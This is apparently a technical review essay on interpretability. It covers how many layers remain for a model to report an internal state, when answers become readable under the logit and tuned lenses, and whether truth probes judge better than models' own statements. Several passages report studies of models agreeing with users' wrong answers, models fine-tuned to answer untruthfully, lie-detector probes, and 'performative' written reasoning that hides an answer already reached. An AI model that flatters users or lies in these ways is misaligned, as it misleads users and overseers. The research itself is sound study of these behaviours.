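Suppose a 64-layer model processes the sentence "The capital of Australia is Sydney". After layer 40, the activation at "Sydney" contains a state that marks the sentence as false. Two hundred tokens later, the user asks whether the model took the sentence to be true. In layers 1 to 40, the answering token can fetch what the lower layers computed about Australia and Sydney, and it can process the question, but it has no access to that state. Layer 41's attention block is the first that can fetch the state, which leaves 24 layers, counting layer 41, to fetch it, process it and produce an answer.

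The fetch may come later than layer 41. Attention finds an earlier position by matching a query computed at the current token against the stored keys. If the query for "did I take that sentence to be true?" is ready only after layer 49, the fetch happens at layer 50, which leaves 15 layers, counting layer 50 itself.

The longest chain is still 24 steps, even with the two hundred tokens in between, because what one token computes at layer 50 is available to later tokens only from layer 51 upwards. The extra tokens do let the model do more work in parallel. Each of them also passes through layers 41 to 64 and could do some work on the state, which adds up to as many as 4,800 layer computations.

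If the 64-layer Qwen models are a guide, the switch from building to refining comes only a few layers after layer 40, so most of the 24 remaining layers mainly adjust the current prediction. This may not be a handicap at the answering token, where the prediction being adjusted is the answer itself. The more likely bottleneck is retrieving the state from earlier tokens, because later tokens seem to take very little from the upper layers of earlier ones.

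Such a fetch is possible from the middle layers, since the 64-layer Qwen model that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested formed a "yes" using only stored keys and values. They injected into 22 layers at once, up to layer 42, so the result doesn't show how much of the trace came from the highest of those layers.

The value of $\ell$ is also uncertain, because a probe may miss an earlier form of the state that the model can already use. If the falsehood of the Sydney sentence were already usable after layer 30, the budget would be 34 layers.

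### Writing it down

Only a sampled token takes information back to the first layer. If the model writes "That's wrong" after the sentence about Sydney, those words enter the next forward pass at the first layer, and all 64 layers can use them. Csordás and colleagues describe chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, as recurrence of this kind. *Physics of Language Models* gives an example in which adding the hidden planning steps to the training data as written text reduced the depth the model needed.

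The channel carries at most about 17 bits per token for a vocabulary of 150,000, while the vector that each token came from has thousands of coordinates. The model also computes a prediction at every position of the prompt, but the software discards all of them except the last. A state that forms halfway through a long prompt can therefore reach the first layer only after the prompt has ended, and only if the model retrieves that state within the 24 layers it uses to compute a new token.

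A later statement based on the written words may be accurate, but it fails Lindsey's criterion of internality because anyone with the transcript could have made it. The words may reveal the state only indirectly. For example, a model that was unsure may have written "probably", and it can use that word as evidence when someone later asks about its confidence.

### Working it out again

The model can also recompute the state instead of reading the original. The words "capital", "Australia" and "Sydney" are still in the context, along with everything the lower layers stored about them. When the user asks about the sentence, the model can judge it again and answer "I took it to be false". The answer is correct, but it would be the same if the original state had been erased. The text caused both the state and the report, so they agree even though the state did not cause the report.

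Recomputing the judgment doesn't obviously save layers. If the judgment takes 40 layers the first time and the answering token follows the same schedule, the judgment is again ready at layer 40, with 24 layers left. The question might allow a shortcut, since a model that has just been asked about truth can devote more of its computation to judging it. Recomputing does remove the need to fetch anything from the upper layers of an earlier token.

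Accuracy alone can't distinguish access from recomputation. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change the state while keeping the text fixed. In the Sydney example, one could patch the activations at "Sydney" after layer 40 so that they carry the state of a true sentence. If the model then reports that it took the sentence to be true, the report depends on the state. If the answer stays the same, the model may have recomputed it, or later layers may have cancelled the patch.

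A second test would stop all later tokens from attending to the sentence at layers 41 to 64. Only the keys and values at those layers can contain the state, so if the answers remain accurate, the model didn't need access to the state. If accuracy falls, the result is harder to interpret, because the block also cuts off access to anything else those layers stored about the sentence.

Concept injection is a version of the first test that uses an artificial state. Nothing in the text accounts for the added concept, so the model can't get the right answer by rereading the text.

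### What a small budget leaves open

The budget sets an upper limit on the steps available but doesn't determine how many a report needs. A bare "yes" might need one attention block to fetch the state and one or two MLP blocks to raise the word's score. Llama 2 7B does much of the work of joining two word pieces in a single layer, and that task similarly involves fetching something from an earlier token and combining it with what is already there. *Physics of Language Models* also notes that $t$ steps of unwritten reasoning don't require $t$ layers. A longer description that compares the state with others or explains where it came from would presumably take more steps, but the model can spread these over many written tokens after the first few words.

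A model may not report a state even when many layers remain after it forms. Injections at layer 11 of Llama-3.1-8B, for example, failed to produce a report. Next-token training doesn't require the upper layers to use a given state, however many of them there are.

No later token can access a state that first exists after the last layer, unless the model writes something that reveals it. If the correct answer about the Sydney sentence is already readable at layer 38 of the answering token, it cannot have come from a state that first formed at layer 40. The model must have recomputed the answer, read it from its own earlier text, or used an earlier form of the state.

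## At what depth does the model's answer become readable?

The next word is the easiest state to follow through the layers, because the output of each forward pass shows what it was. It is also a baseline for self-reports, since a "yes" to a question about the model's own state is a next word too. In the 64-layer Qwen model that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested, that "yes" became readable at a relative depth of about 0.75. Whether this is late depends on the depth at which ordinary answers become readable.

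### Early guesses

In the original logit lens post, nostalgebraist briefly described early guesses that later layers refine, but did not measure how often this happens. Gupta and colleagues measured this with the tuned lens on Wikipedia passages cut off at random points. At the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, the top token was one of the ten most frequent tokens more than 75% of the time, although those ten made up only about a third of the model's final predictions. About 80% of these early guesses had changed by the last layer.

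The logit lens instead ranks rare tokens first in the early layers. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the lens failing to decode those layers. There are tens of thousands of rare tokens, so a meaningless readout usually ranks one of them first.

The tuned lens may be biased, because in Claude its early advantage came from an offset that is the same for every prompt. Gupta and colleagues retrained the lens so that "the" counted for a thousandth as much, and "the" was still the second most common top word in the early layers. This makes a simple training bias less likely, but it doesn't show how much of the lens's output comes from the offset rather than the activations. An early "the" is therefore weak evidence that the model has predicted anything yet.

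### When has a prediction settled?

By one definition, a model's answer settles at the layer after which the top-ranked word stops changing. Gupta and colleagues describe earlier work in which this often happened before the last layer, while later layers kept adjusting the top word's lead over other words. A 2024 study by Lioubashevski and colleagues extended this finding to lower-ranked words, which settle roughly in order of rank.

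Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, compare the whole distribution instead of the top word. At each layer they take the logit lens's probabilities $p_\ell$ and measure how far they are from the model's final ones, $p_L$:

$$D_\ell = H\!\left(\frac{p_L + p_\ell}{2}\right) - \frac{H(p_L) + H(p_\ell)}{2}$$

The entropy $H$ is high when the probability is spread over many words. With logarithms to base 2, $D_\ell$ is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no word in common. A token counts as settled at the first layer where $D_\ell$ is 0.5 or less.

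This threshold is loose. Suppose the model's final output gives "13" a probability of 90% and "12" 10%. If the lens at a middle layer gives "13" only 15% and "12" 85%, the divergence is about 0.46, so the token already counts as settled even though the lens still ranks "12" first. The measure also ignores any later layer where the distributions move apart again.

Settling depth seems to be related to accuracy. Chen and colleagues computed the share of tokens that settled in roughly the last 15% of the layers (layer 31 or later in the 36-layer GPT-OSS-120B). Across eight model variants and four sets of maths and science questions, this share had an average correlation of 0.69 with accuracy, compared with −0.59 for response length. They sorted the responses into five groups, so each correlation rests on only five points. The share's correlation with accuracy was negative in two of the 32 combinations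 of model variant and question set.

Hu (2026), in *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, applied the logit lens to six other current open models of 7 to 21 billion parameters, including Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20B, and found that tokens also settle late in most of them. Some of this lateness is probably due to the logit lens itself, since the tuned lens decoded the answer in Claude well before the logit lens did.

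*Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models* (2025) reports that the correct word forms at around the middle layers and that later layers then raise its probability, in some cases to nearly 100%. The final probability of the predicted word varies. When GPT-2 XL completed idioms in the test by Brothers and colleagues, the average loss on the word it predicted was 0.43 for correct completions and 1.91 for wrong ones, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 65% and 15%.

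### Easy tokens and hard tokens

In one GPT-OSS-120B answer that Chen and colleagues plotted, words such as "and" and "is" settled at fairly shallow layers, while the result "13" and the answer choice "(D)" settled only deep in the network. Grammar and the neighbouring words nearly determine an "and", but the model has to compute a result before predicting it. After its first appearance, "13" surfaced at earlier layers, presumably because the model could copy it from the text.

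The same token can therefore be harder to predict in some contexts than in others. The facts that Gupta and colleagues tested also show this. When the answer was a single token, it first reached the top rank at around layer 15 of 32 in Pythia 6.9B and layer 20 of 32 in Llama 3 8B. The first token of a longer answer reached it at around layer 25 in both models. Later tokens are easier because, once the model has written "New York", it needs little computation to add "City".

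A lens might produce such differences by itself, for example by reading frequent words more easily. *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (2026) offers a check that doesn't use a lens. It studied small models that run the same layers repeatedly and stop at a depth that varies by token. In the larger model, whitespace stopped after 3.58 rounds on average, numerals after 3.81 and words after 4.25. These differences are small, and in the smaller model, trained on simple children's stories, numerals took longest. The paper attributes this different order to the training text, since the stories contain simple recurring arithmetic that rewards extra computation.

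### Correct answers that later layers replace

An answer readable in the middle layers may not be the one the model gives. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, gave models up to 40 worked examples of a classification task before asking about a new case. In some prompts, every example had the wrong label. "Beet" might be labelled "sport", and so would every other vegetable. The researchers used the logit lens to read the model's answer at each layer.

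In the early layers, accuracy was similar with correct and false examples. It then diverged sharply, rising with correct examples and falling with false ones. In GPT-J, a 28-layer model, the divergence happened between layers 13 and 14 (a relative depth of about 0.5) for nearly all of the 14 main datasets. In Llama 2 7B, it happened between layers 13 and 17 of 32.

| GPT-J, average over 14 datasets | Correct examples | False examples |
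|---|---|---|
| Full model | 65.5% | 37.4% |
| Layers after 16 switched off | 64.0% | 47.7% |

Switching off the upper layers recovered about 10 of the 28 percentage points of accuracy that the model lost to false examples. At layer 16, false examples had already lowered accuracy by 16 points, so the model does not simply work out the right answer and then discard it. The gain varies by model. In GPT-NeoX, it was less than one point, which is within the margin of error.

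Attention seems to cause most of the damage in GPT-J's late layers. Switching off only the late attention heads raised accuracy to 47.6%, almost as much as switching off the late layers entirely, while switching off only the late MLP blocks had little effect. Halawi and colleagues traced part of the problem to heads that attend to the earlier false labels and copy them. Removing five of these heads, about 1% of the total, closed an average of 39% of the accuracy gap between prompts with correct examples and prompts with false ones.

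These heads show that upper layers can use information from earlier tokens to change the answer. This is consistent with the finding by Csordás and colleagues that later tokens make little use of what upper layers compute. A copied label was in the residual stream from the start, so the heads may be retrieving information that the upper layers didn't compute.

*In-Context Fixation* (2026) reports a more extreme case, also with misleading labels. In the 16-layer Llama-3.2-1B, the logit lens found the correct answer almost 100% of the time at layers 9 to 11 but 0% of the time by layer 14. Accuracy in the control condition also fell, to 49%, so the misleading labels can't explain the whole drop. Patching activations between the two conditions at five layers recovered 89% of the difference, so the effect is unlikely to be an artifact of the lens.

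A model can replace its answer as late as the last layer. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), models counted the characters in a word. Probes could recover the count from the activations, but the final layer's MLP block removed about 7.5% of the correct answer's probability.

Late suppression can also be what the user wants. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) tested a 28-layer model that was told not to use a particular word. The word's probability was close to zero through layer 21 and then rose. When the model avoided the word, the probability peaked at around layer 25 and then fell, and when it used the word, the probability kept rising. Even in the cases where the model avoided the word, someone reading only layer 25 could easily have predicted that it would use it.

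### A user's mistaken opinion

Models often agree with users who are wrong, a tendency known as sycophancy. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, took questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 academic subjects, and added a sentence endorsing a wrong answer, such as "I believe the right answer is B". Seven models chose the user's answer 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%. Whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert made almost no difference.

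Wang and colleagues used the logit lens to score the correct letter and the user's letter at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Neither letter had a clear lead in the first ten layers. Between layers 16 and 19 of 32 (0.5 to 0.59 of the model's depth), the correct letter pulled ahead when the prompt left out the user's opinion, and the user's letter pulled ahead when the prompt included it.

When the prompt contained an opinion, the correct letter never had a strong lead at any layer. The opinion seems to have kept the model from forming a preference for that letter, at least one that the logit lens can detect. Despite the paper's title, then, this is not a clear case of a model overriding an answer it had already reached. A truth probe might still find the correct answer in those layers, because it doesn't depend on the model preparing to output a letter.

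The patching test can't show where the preference arose either. Wang and colleagues replaced the activation in the sycophantic run with one from the neutral run, which reduced agreement by 36%, and the reverse swap raised it to 47%. But they did this at layer 32, the last one, and only the output step comes after it, so the swap more or less replaces the answer itself.

A correct answer in the middle layers may also be a default that happens to be right. Gupta and colleagues found that on ordinary MMLU questions, the top-ranked letter kept switching from layer to layer, with some bias towards A in the middle. On a sentiment task, "positive" ranked first, on average, until the last layer. Researchers therefore need to vary which option is correct before they treat a correct middle-layer answer as knowledge.

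### The *Reasoning Theater* probes

So far, the instruments have read one token at a time. Reasoning models write hundreds or thousands of tokens before they answer, and the information about the answer may be at only a few of them. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, dealt with this by using an attention probe, which reads one layer at all positions so far. In its simplest form, it learns a vector $q$ that determines how much weight each position gets:

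$$z_\ell = \sum_{i} \alpha_i\, h_\ell(i), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{\,q \cdot h_\ell(i)}}{\sum_j e^{\,q \cdot h_\ell(j)}}$$

A linear classifier then predicts the answer from the weighted average $z_\ell$. Boppana and colleagues trained one such probe for each layer of DeepSeek-R1, using reasoning texts cut off at random points. Each probe predicted the letter the model would eventually choose, correct or not. They tested the probes on 528 held-out questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU.

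| Probe | Best layer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Attention probe | 32 | 87.98% |
| Linear probe on single tokens | 32 | 31.85% |
| Attention probe trained on random labels | 25 | 28.24% |

Chance was about 28%. At layer 32 of the same model, the attention probe recovers the answer nearly 90% of the time, while the linear probe finds almost nothing about it. The layer at which the answer becomes readable therefore always depends on the decoder, including which positions it can read.

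The random-label control mainly rules out overlap between the training and test sets, so it is only weak evidence that the probe isn't solving the questions itself. The same kind of probe did much worse on DeepSeek-R1's lower layers, which is stronger evidence. Those layers process the same text, so a probe that could solve the questions itself should succeed there too. This argument is weaker for GPT-OSS-120B, because probes on its first few layers also had some success.

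The onset is unclear even for one decoder. The paper says in one place that the answer is decodable in the second half of DeepSeek-R1's layers, and in another that it is decodable from layer 20 onwards, about a third of the way through the model.

### Depth within a token and progress through a text

Boppana and colleagues plotted accuracy against both layer and position in the text, which separates two meanings of "early". An answer can be early because it appears in a low layer or because it appears after the model has written few tokens.

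On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, the better probes on DeepSeek-R1 beat chance before the model had written any reasoning. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, probe accuracy rose gradually as the model reasoned. The answers to these harder questions became readable later in the text, but the probes worked in the same band of layers on both datasets.

Smaller models showed a similar delay. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, the probe started near chance on MMLU-Redux and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning.

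Sometimes a probe can decode the model's final answer before the text states it. Asked what the term "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the options three times. From the first step, the probe predicted the final answer with over 90% confidence, and its prediction never changed. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative. As evidence, they found that stopping the model once the probe reached 95% confidence cut token use on MMLU-Redux by 68% and kept 97% of the original performance.

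However, the model's written reasoning can still change an answer after a probe has decoded it with high confidence. On a question about Python, the probe reached 90% for an answer that would have been right in Python 2. That answer had been readable for many steps when, at step 38, the reasoning identified the version as Python 3, and both the text and the probe switched answers.

In a reasoning model, the layer at which an answer becomes readable reflects only part of the computation behind it. If the answer to a hard question first becomes readable at layer 20 after the model has written 500 tokens, the model has made about 500 passes through all its layers, with each token it wrote fed into the next pass.

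## At what depth does truth become readable, and do probes judge better than the model's own statements?

A probe can decode a model's answer without showing whether that answer is true. The probes in *Reasoning Theater*, for example, predicted which letter DeepSeek-R1 would choose, whether or not that letter was correct. To find the depth at which a model separates true from false, researchers need probes trained on labels for truth rather than for the model's choice. Such probes are often more accurate than the model's own statements, and some researchers have concluded that models contain knowledge they don't express.

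### Truth, correctness and lying

Papers on "truthfulness" run together three kinds of probe. A truth probe predicts whether a given statement is true. A correctness probe predicts whether the model's own answer is right. A lie detector predicts whether the model is asserting something that it represents as false. Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia, which is Canberra:

| The model represents as the capital | Instruction | Answer | True? | Lie? |
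|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | be honest | Canberra | yes | no |
| Sydney | be honest | Sydney | no | no |
| Canberra | lie | Sydney | no | yes |
| Sydney | lie | Canberra | yes | yes |

An honest mistake is false without being a lie, and a misinformed liar can tell the truth.

Truth probes and correctness probes are applied to text from different sources. In a truth dataset, the researcher supplies the false statements, and the model may assign many of them a low probability. When the model writes a wrong answer itself, it has assigned that answer a relatively high probability, so the error should be harder to detect. However, a correctness probe can succeed just by detecting that a question is hard, without any information about the right answer.

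Which of these a probe detects depends mostly on its training data. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compared eight published linear probes and found that some of those presented as deception probes had effectively learned from the labels of a lie detector. One truth probe, trained on bare statements about cities and translations, can perform poorly on chat text.

### Where truth becomes readable

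Most of these studies score probes by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true item above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, trained a linear probe at every layer of three chat models. The four datasets each had 400 items, half of them true. Each probe used the hidden state at the last token of the answer. The table gives the best layer and its AUC.

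| Dataset | Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) | Mistral-7B (32 layers) | Qwen2.5-7B (28 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 13 (0.914) | 16 (0.904) | 19 (0.915) |
| FEVER (claims checked against Wikipedia) | 17 (0.955) | 14 (0.960) | 20 (0.921) |
| HaluEval-QA (questions with a supporting passage) | 15 (0.998) | 18 (0.998) | 19 (0.997) |
| Simple generated facts | 32 (1.00) | 18 (0.998) | 17 (1.00) |

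On the first three datasets, the peak fell at a relative depth of 0.41 to 0.56 in Llama and Mistral and at about 0.7 in Qwen. The exact layer means little, because the curves are almost flat near their peaks and each test set had only about 80 items. A similar probe on Llama scored about 0.998 on HaluEval-QA from layer 12 to layer 24, and the peak at layer 32 on simple facts is a tie among many layers. It's safer to say that truth becomes readable by the middle of these models and stays readable, with a small decline near the output.

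These are truth probes, despite the word "hallucination" in the title, because the benchmarks supplied every answer. Part of the signal on HaluEval-QA may also be shallow, since a single first-layer measure of how widely the last token spreads its attention reached an AUC of 0.866 to 0.941. Aiersilan suggests that attention concentrates when the passage supports the answer, but a difference in answer length could have a similar effect.

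In *Truth is Universal* (2024), Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler found the widest separation between true and false statements in Llama-3-8B at around layer 12 of 32, somewhat earlier than these peaks. In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma also found that probe accuracy usually peaked in the middle layers, in four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. Their prompts told the model to support or refute statements about subjects such as borders, politics or films. The probes read the last token before the model began to write and predicted whether the assigned side was true.

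Adarsh and colleagues then asked whether the direction that separates true from false stays the same when the prompt includes a relevant passage. For each statement, they subtracted the activation for the false side from the activation for the true side, with and without the passage, and measured the angle between the two differences. In early layers the angle was close to 90 degrees. It was smallest near layer 15 in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B, and between layers 20 and 25 in the two smaller models. When the passage contradicted what the model had learned in training, the angle grew again in the later layers of three of the four models. A truth probe trained on bare statements should therefore transfer best to prompts with a passage in the middle layers. However, the two activations for a statement also differ in whether the model is about to support or refute it, with or without the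 passage, so some of the agreement in the middle layers may come from this difference and not from truth.

A logic test shows the rise most clearly. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave Qwen3-0.6B, a 28-layer model, sets of premises with a candidate conclusion and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions did, and the rest were valid conclusions made invalid by one edit. The researchers trained each probe on 29 of 30 logical structures and tested it on the remaining one. The probes' AUC was at most 0.60 through layer 4 and reached 0.95 to 0.96 by layer 16 (0.57 of the model's depth).

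The same probe can also detect different things at different depths. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment on models fine-tuned to answer untruthfully in certain contexts. Where these models answered truthfully, the correct answer was also the answer they were about to give, so a probe trained there could have learned to predict either. In the untruthful contexts, these probes usually still gave the correct answer in the middle layers, but in later layers they sometimes predicted the model's untruthful answer instead. A drop in a truth probe's accuracy near the output may therefore mean that the probe is predicting the model's answer, rather than that the truth has disappeared. Probes trained with correct labels in the untruthful contexts recovered the truth nearly as well as in truthful ones.

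### Asking the model instead

Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, compared probing with direct questioning in GPT2-XL and GPT-J. They used yes-or-no questions from web searches (BoolQ), science exam questions with one right and one wrong option (SciQ), and true or false claims written by crowdworkers (CREAK). They questioned each model by comparing the probabilities it gave to the two possible answers. The probe was a logistic regression on the last layer, trained on each dataset's training examples.

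| Accuracy | BoolQ | SciQ | CREAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, question | 61.8% | 76.1% | 51.1% |
| GPT2-XL, probe | 62.9% | 78.8% | 63.5% |
| GPT-J, question | 61.8% | 84.1% | 50.4% |
| GPT-J, probe | 62.5% | 88.6% | 71.0% |

The probe was more accurate in every comparison, though on BoolQ by about a point or less. Its accuracy did not change substantially when other layers were used. This is compatible with the later profiles if the layers tried were past the initial rise, because accuracy changes little after that.

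Liu, Casper and colleagues attribute most of the probes' advantage to calibration. A predictor is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 70% are right. GPT-J's probes were well calibrated on all three datasets, while its direct answers were reasonably calibrated only on SciQ. The probabilities for direct answers are those of the answer tokens, not a confidence that the model states. Calibration alone doesn't guarantee better accuracy, because reducing every 95% to 70%, for example, doesn't change which answer the model prefers. Accuracy improves only if the correction moves some answers across the 50% line, which happens when the model favours one answer regardless of the question. The near-chance results on CREAK seem to reflect such a bias, although the paper didn't test for it.

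If probes were more accurate because models gave answers that they represented as false, we would expect the probe to be confidently right in many cases where the model was confidently wrong. Such cases were rare in BoolQ and SciQ, where the model was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. They were common only in CREAK, which also had many probe errors. In most other disagreements, the probe or the model had low confidence. A tuned weighted average of the two predictions was more accurate than the probe alone in four of the six comparisons, and it raised GPT-J's accuracy on SciQ from 88.6% to 90.5%. The direct answers therefore contained some information that the linear probe missed.

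The comparison also favoured the probe, which learned from a full set of labelled examples what the annotators counted as true, where to place the cutoff between true and false, and any quirks of wording that correlated with the label. The model received one untuned prompt. To even this out, Liu, Casper and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct question-and-answer pairs. Questioning the fine-tuned model then beat the probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, and lost by 1.7 on BoolQ. Fine-tuning overcorrects in one respect because it changes the model's weights, so these results show what GPT2-XL could learn to say, whereas the probe was trained to read the original model.

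### A misplaced threshold

The logic test shows how much of a probe's lead can come from a lean towards one answer. Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to all 1,200 questions, so its accuracy was exactly 50%, while a probe on the same activations reached 89.8%. Villuri and colleagues looked at the margin between the two answers in the model's final scores:

$$m = \text{logit(YES)} - \text{logit(NO)}$$

If the model has to choose one of the two words, it chooses YES whenever the margin $m$ is above 0. The margin was always positive, and its mean was 4.6 standard deviations above 0. But valid conclusions tended to have higher margins than invalid ones, with an AUC of 0.887. For example, if a valid conclusion has a margin of 3.4 and an invalid one 2.5, the model answers YES to both, but the researchers' fitted cutoff of about 2.93 separates them. Moving the cutoff from 0 to the fitted value raised accuracy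 from 50.0% to 81.0% on logical structures not used in the fitting.

Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. Accuracy rose to 81.4%, the average margin fell to almost exactly zero, and the ranking of the conclusions changed little. Letting the model reason in writing first raised accuracy to 90.2%, about level with the probe, so the model could state the verdict it had appeared to conceal without the probe's help.

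| Qwen3 model | Accuracy of free answers | AUC of the margin | AUC of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 50.0% | 0.887 | 0.964 |
| 4B | 93.2% | 0.979 | 0.989 |
| 8B | 84.8% | 0.980 | 0.989 |

When the comparison doesn't depend on a cutoff, the probe's lead is modest in the smallest model and tiny in the others. The 8B model's free answers were worse than the 4B model's largely because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO. Training the models to please users doesn't seem to have caused the lean, because the 0.6B model already had it before that training.

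Moving the cutoff doesn't fix every failure. When the 4B model had to answer "B" for a valid conclusion and "A" for an invalid one, the AUC of its margin fell as low as 0.03, depending on the order of the options. At 0.03, the model was separating valid from invalid conclusions almost perfectly but giving each the wrong letter. Judging validity and matching that judgment to the requested word are different steps, and the model can complete the first but fail at the second.

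These are small models on an artificial task, and factual questions may be different. According to Villuri and colleagues, *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) probed the tokens that contain the answer and reported that models sometimes encode the correct answer while generating a wrong one. Villuri and colleagues also describe *Inside-Out* (2025), in which Gekhman and colleagues scored candidate answers to factual questions from hidden states and from the model's token probabilities. The hidden states did better by a relative 40%, for example 70 against 50. A lean towards YES can't easily explain this, because the baseline used the model's probabilities and not only its final answer. But a scorer trained on hidden states benefits from labels, and the probability of a multi-word answer also depends on its phrasing and length. *Inside-Out* is still stronger evidence of hidden knowledge than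 a comparison with the model's final answer would be.

### Is the model's own answer right?

Correctness probes also have to outperform simpler predictors. When Villuri and colleagues had models write the conclusions themselves, probes appeared to predict which ones were correct, but ten visible features, such as length and completeness, did better. In the 4B model, the features reached an AUC of 0.947 on new material under strict grading, compared with 0.818 for the probe. These models often failed by writing fragments, which a reader can spot from the text alone. Four measures of difficulty, including the number of premises and prompt length, also beat every probe applied before the answer began.

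*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), which studies models that run the same layers repeatedly, had a similar result. It used a probe to pick one of four sampled answers to each question. On 39 questions with both right and wrong samples, the probe picked a correct answer 34 times, where random choice would average 23. A selector that used only surface features such as length picked correctly 35 times, mostly by avoiding samples with no readable final answer. Another useful control, used in *Masked by Consensus* (2026), is to predict one model's correctness from a different model's activations on the same question. If both models' activations predict correctness equally well, the probe may only be detecting how difficult the question is.

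Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LUMOS*, studied the OLMo 2 models, whose training data is public, so they could check which facts the models had encountered. On four-option questions about things mentioned only once in the training data, the 7B model answered 53.6% correctly, while a linear probe scored 84.3%. They take this as evidence that the model stores rare facts but fails to retrieve them. However, the probe's task was to separate correct answers from incorrect ones, so it could score 84% by detecting which names the model had barely learned, even if the activations never contained the missing answer. Guessing would also score 25% on the questions but 50% on the probe's task. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the two scores aren't directly comparable and rely on rankings across conditions instead.

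Ye and colleagues also asked the models whether their own answers were right. On academic facts from the training data, the accuracy of these judgments rose from 28.0% in the 7B model to 83.8% in the 32B model, while the probe's score fell from 80.2% to 71.3%. The base rates suggest that the large model has not really overtaken its probe. The 7B model answered 75.5% of the questions correctly, so calling every answer wrong would have scored 24.5%. The 32B model answered 83.0% correctly, so calling every answer right would have scored 83.0%. Both models' judgments were within four points of these scores. On events after its training, the 32B model's judgments were 54.8% and 53.5% accurate, slightly worse than calling every answer wrong. Ye and colleagues note that they did not account for the balance of right and wrong answers. Comparing probes with self-judgments requires a measure that doesn't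 reward always giving the same verdict, such as AUC.

### Probes on new datasets

If probes detect truth in general, they should work on datasets they weren't trained on. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a probe for Llama-2-7B-chat on TruthfulQA alone and tested it on eight other datasets.

| Method | Accuracy on TruthfulQA | Average on eight other datasets |
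|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 82.3% | 54.4% |
| Fine-tuned model | 79.5% | 56.5% |
| Asking the original model whether the answer is correct | 63.0% | 63.3% |

On data unlike its training data, the probe did worse than asking the model directly. But the fine-tuned model did almost as badly as the probe, so the failure comes more from trying to learn truth from one dataset than from using a probe.

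Other work also finds that truth probes generalize poorly. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025), probes generally failed on new tasks, though they transferred better between tasks whose truth directions overlapped. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reworded statements while keeping their meaning and concluded that truth representations depend on superficial resemblance to training text. *The Truth Was Never Gone* reports that a 2026 study reduced probes on a 27-billion-parameter model to chance performance by changing only the style of the text.

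Bürger and colleagues explained why a probe can fail as soon as a statement contains "not". In their account, truth occupies two directions. Let $t$ be $+1$ for a true statement and $-1$ for a false one, and let $p$ be $+1$ for an affirmative statement and $-1$ for a negated one. Leaving out what all statements share, the activation is roughly

$$h \approx t\,g + t\,p\,d$$

The direction $g$ marks truth in general, and $d$ reverses when the statement is negated. A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns $g + d$. If the two directions are at right angles, the probe's score on any statement is

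$$(g+d)\cdot h = t\left(\lVert g\rVert^2 + p\,\lVert d\rVert^2\right)$$

For affirmative statements, both terms help. For negated statements, the $d$ term is subtracted, so the probe is at chance if $g$ and $d$ have the same length and systematically wrong if $d$ is longer. Training on both kinds of statement cancels $d$ and leaves $g$.

The same reasoning suggests that more varied training data should produce better probes. When Liu, Chen and colleagues trained on more than 40 datasets, accuracy on new kinds of task rose to about 70%, better than questioning the model directly. Ten examples per dataset were enough, so variety mattered more than quantity. Because this probe combined attention heads from different layers, its accuracy can't be attributed to any one depth.

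Lies remain harder to detect. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes on Llama-3.3-70B transferred well among five types of truth but failed to detect sycophantic lies. Probes trained on another kind of lie scored about 0.28 on ordinary truths, so they tended to rank false statements above true ones. Probes trained on every type at once worked well on all of them, so a direction that covers these cases exists, but researchers needed labelled lies to find it. Sycophancy was closer to the other types of truth in base models than in chat models, which suggests that chat training moves it away.

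### From "a probe can tell" to "the model knows"

A probe may also succeed by detecting a feature of the text that only correlates with truth. In the logic test, Villuri and colleagues removed the premises from the prompt, which makes it impossible to judge whether a conclusion follows. A probe still reached an AUC of 0.817, compared with 0.962 when the premises were present. Many of the invalid conclusions were negated sentences that sounded less plausible on their own. When conclusions were edited only by swapping the roles of two things in the sentence, the probe's AUC was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them. This gap is good evidence that the activations reflect a comparison with the premises.

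The researchers also built a test in which no answer could sound implausible. The model read a list of moves on a grid and judged a claim about the final position. On routes of two or three moves, the probe reached 0.704 and the margin 0.587, and on longer routes both were near chance. The model answered YES to every claim on both short and long routes, so readers couldn't tell from its answers alone whether it had made a partial judgment or none.

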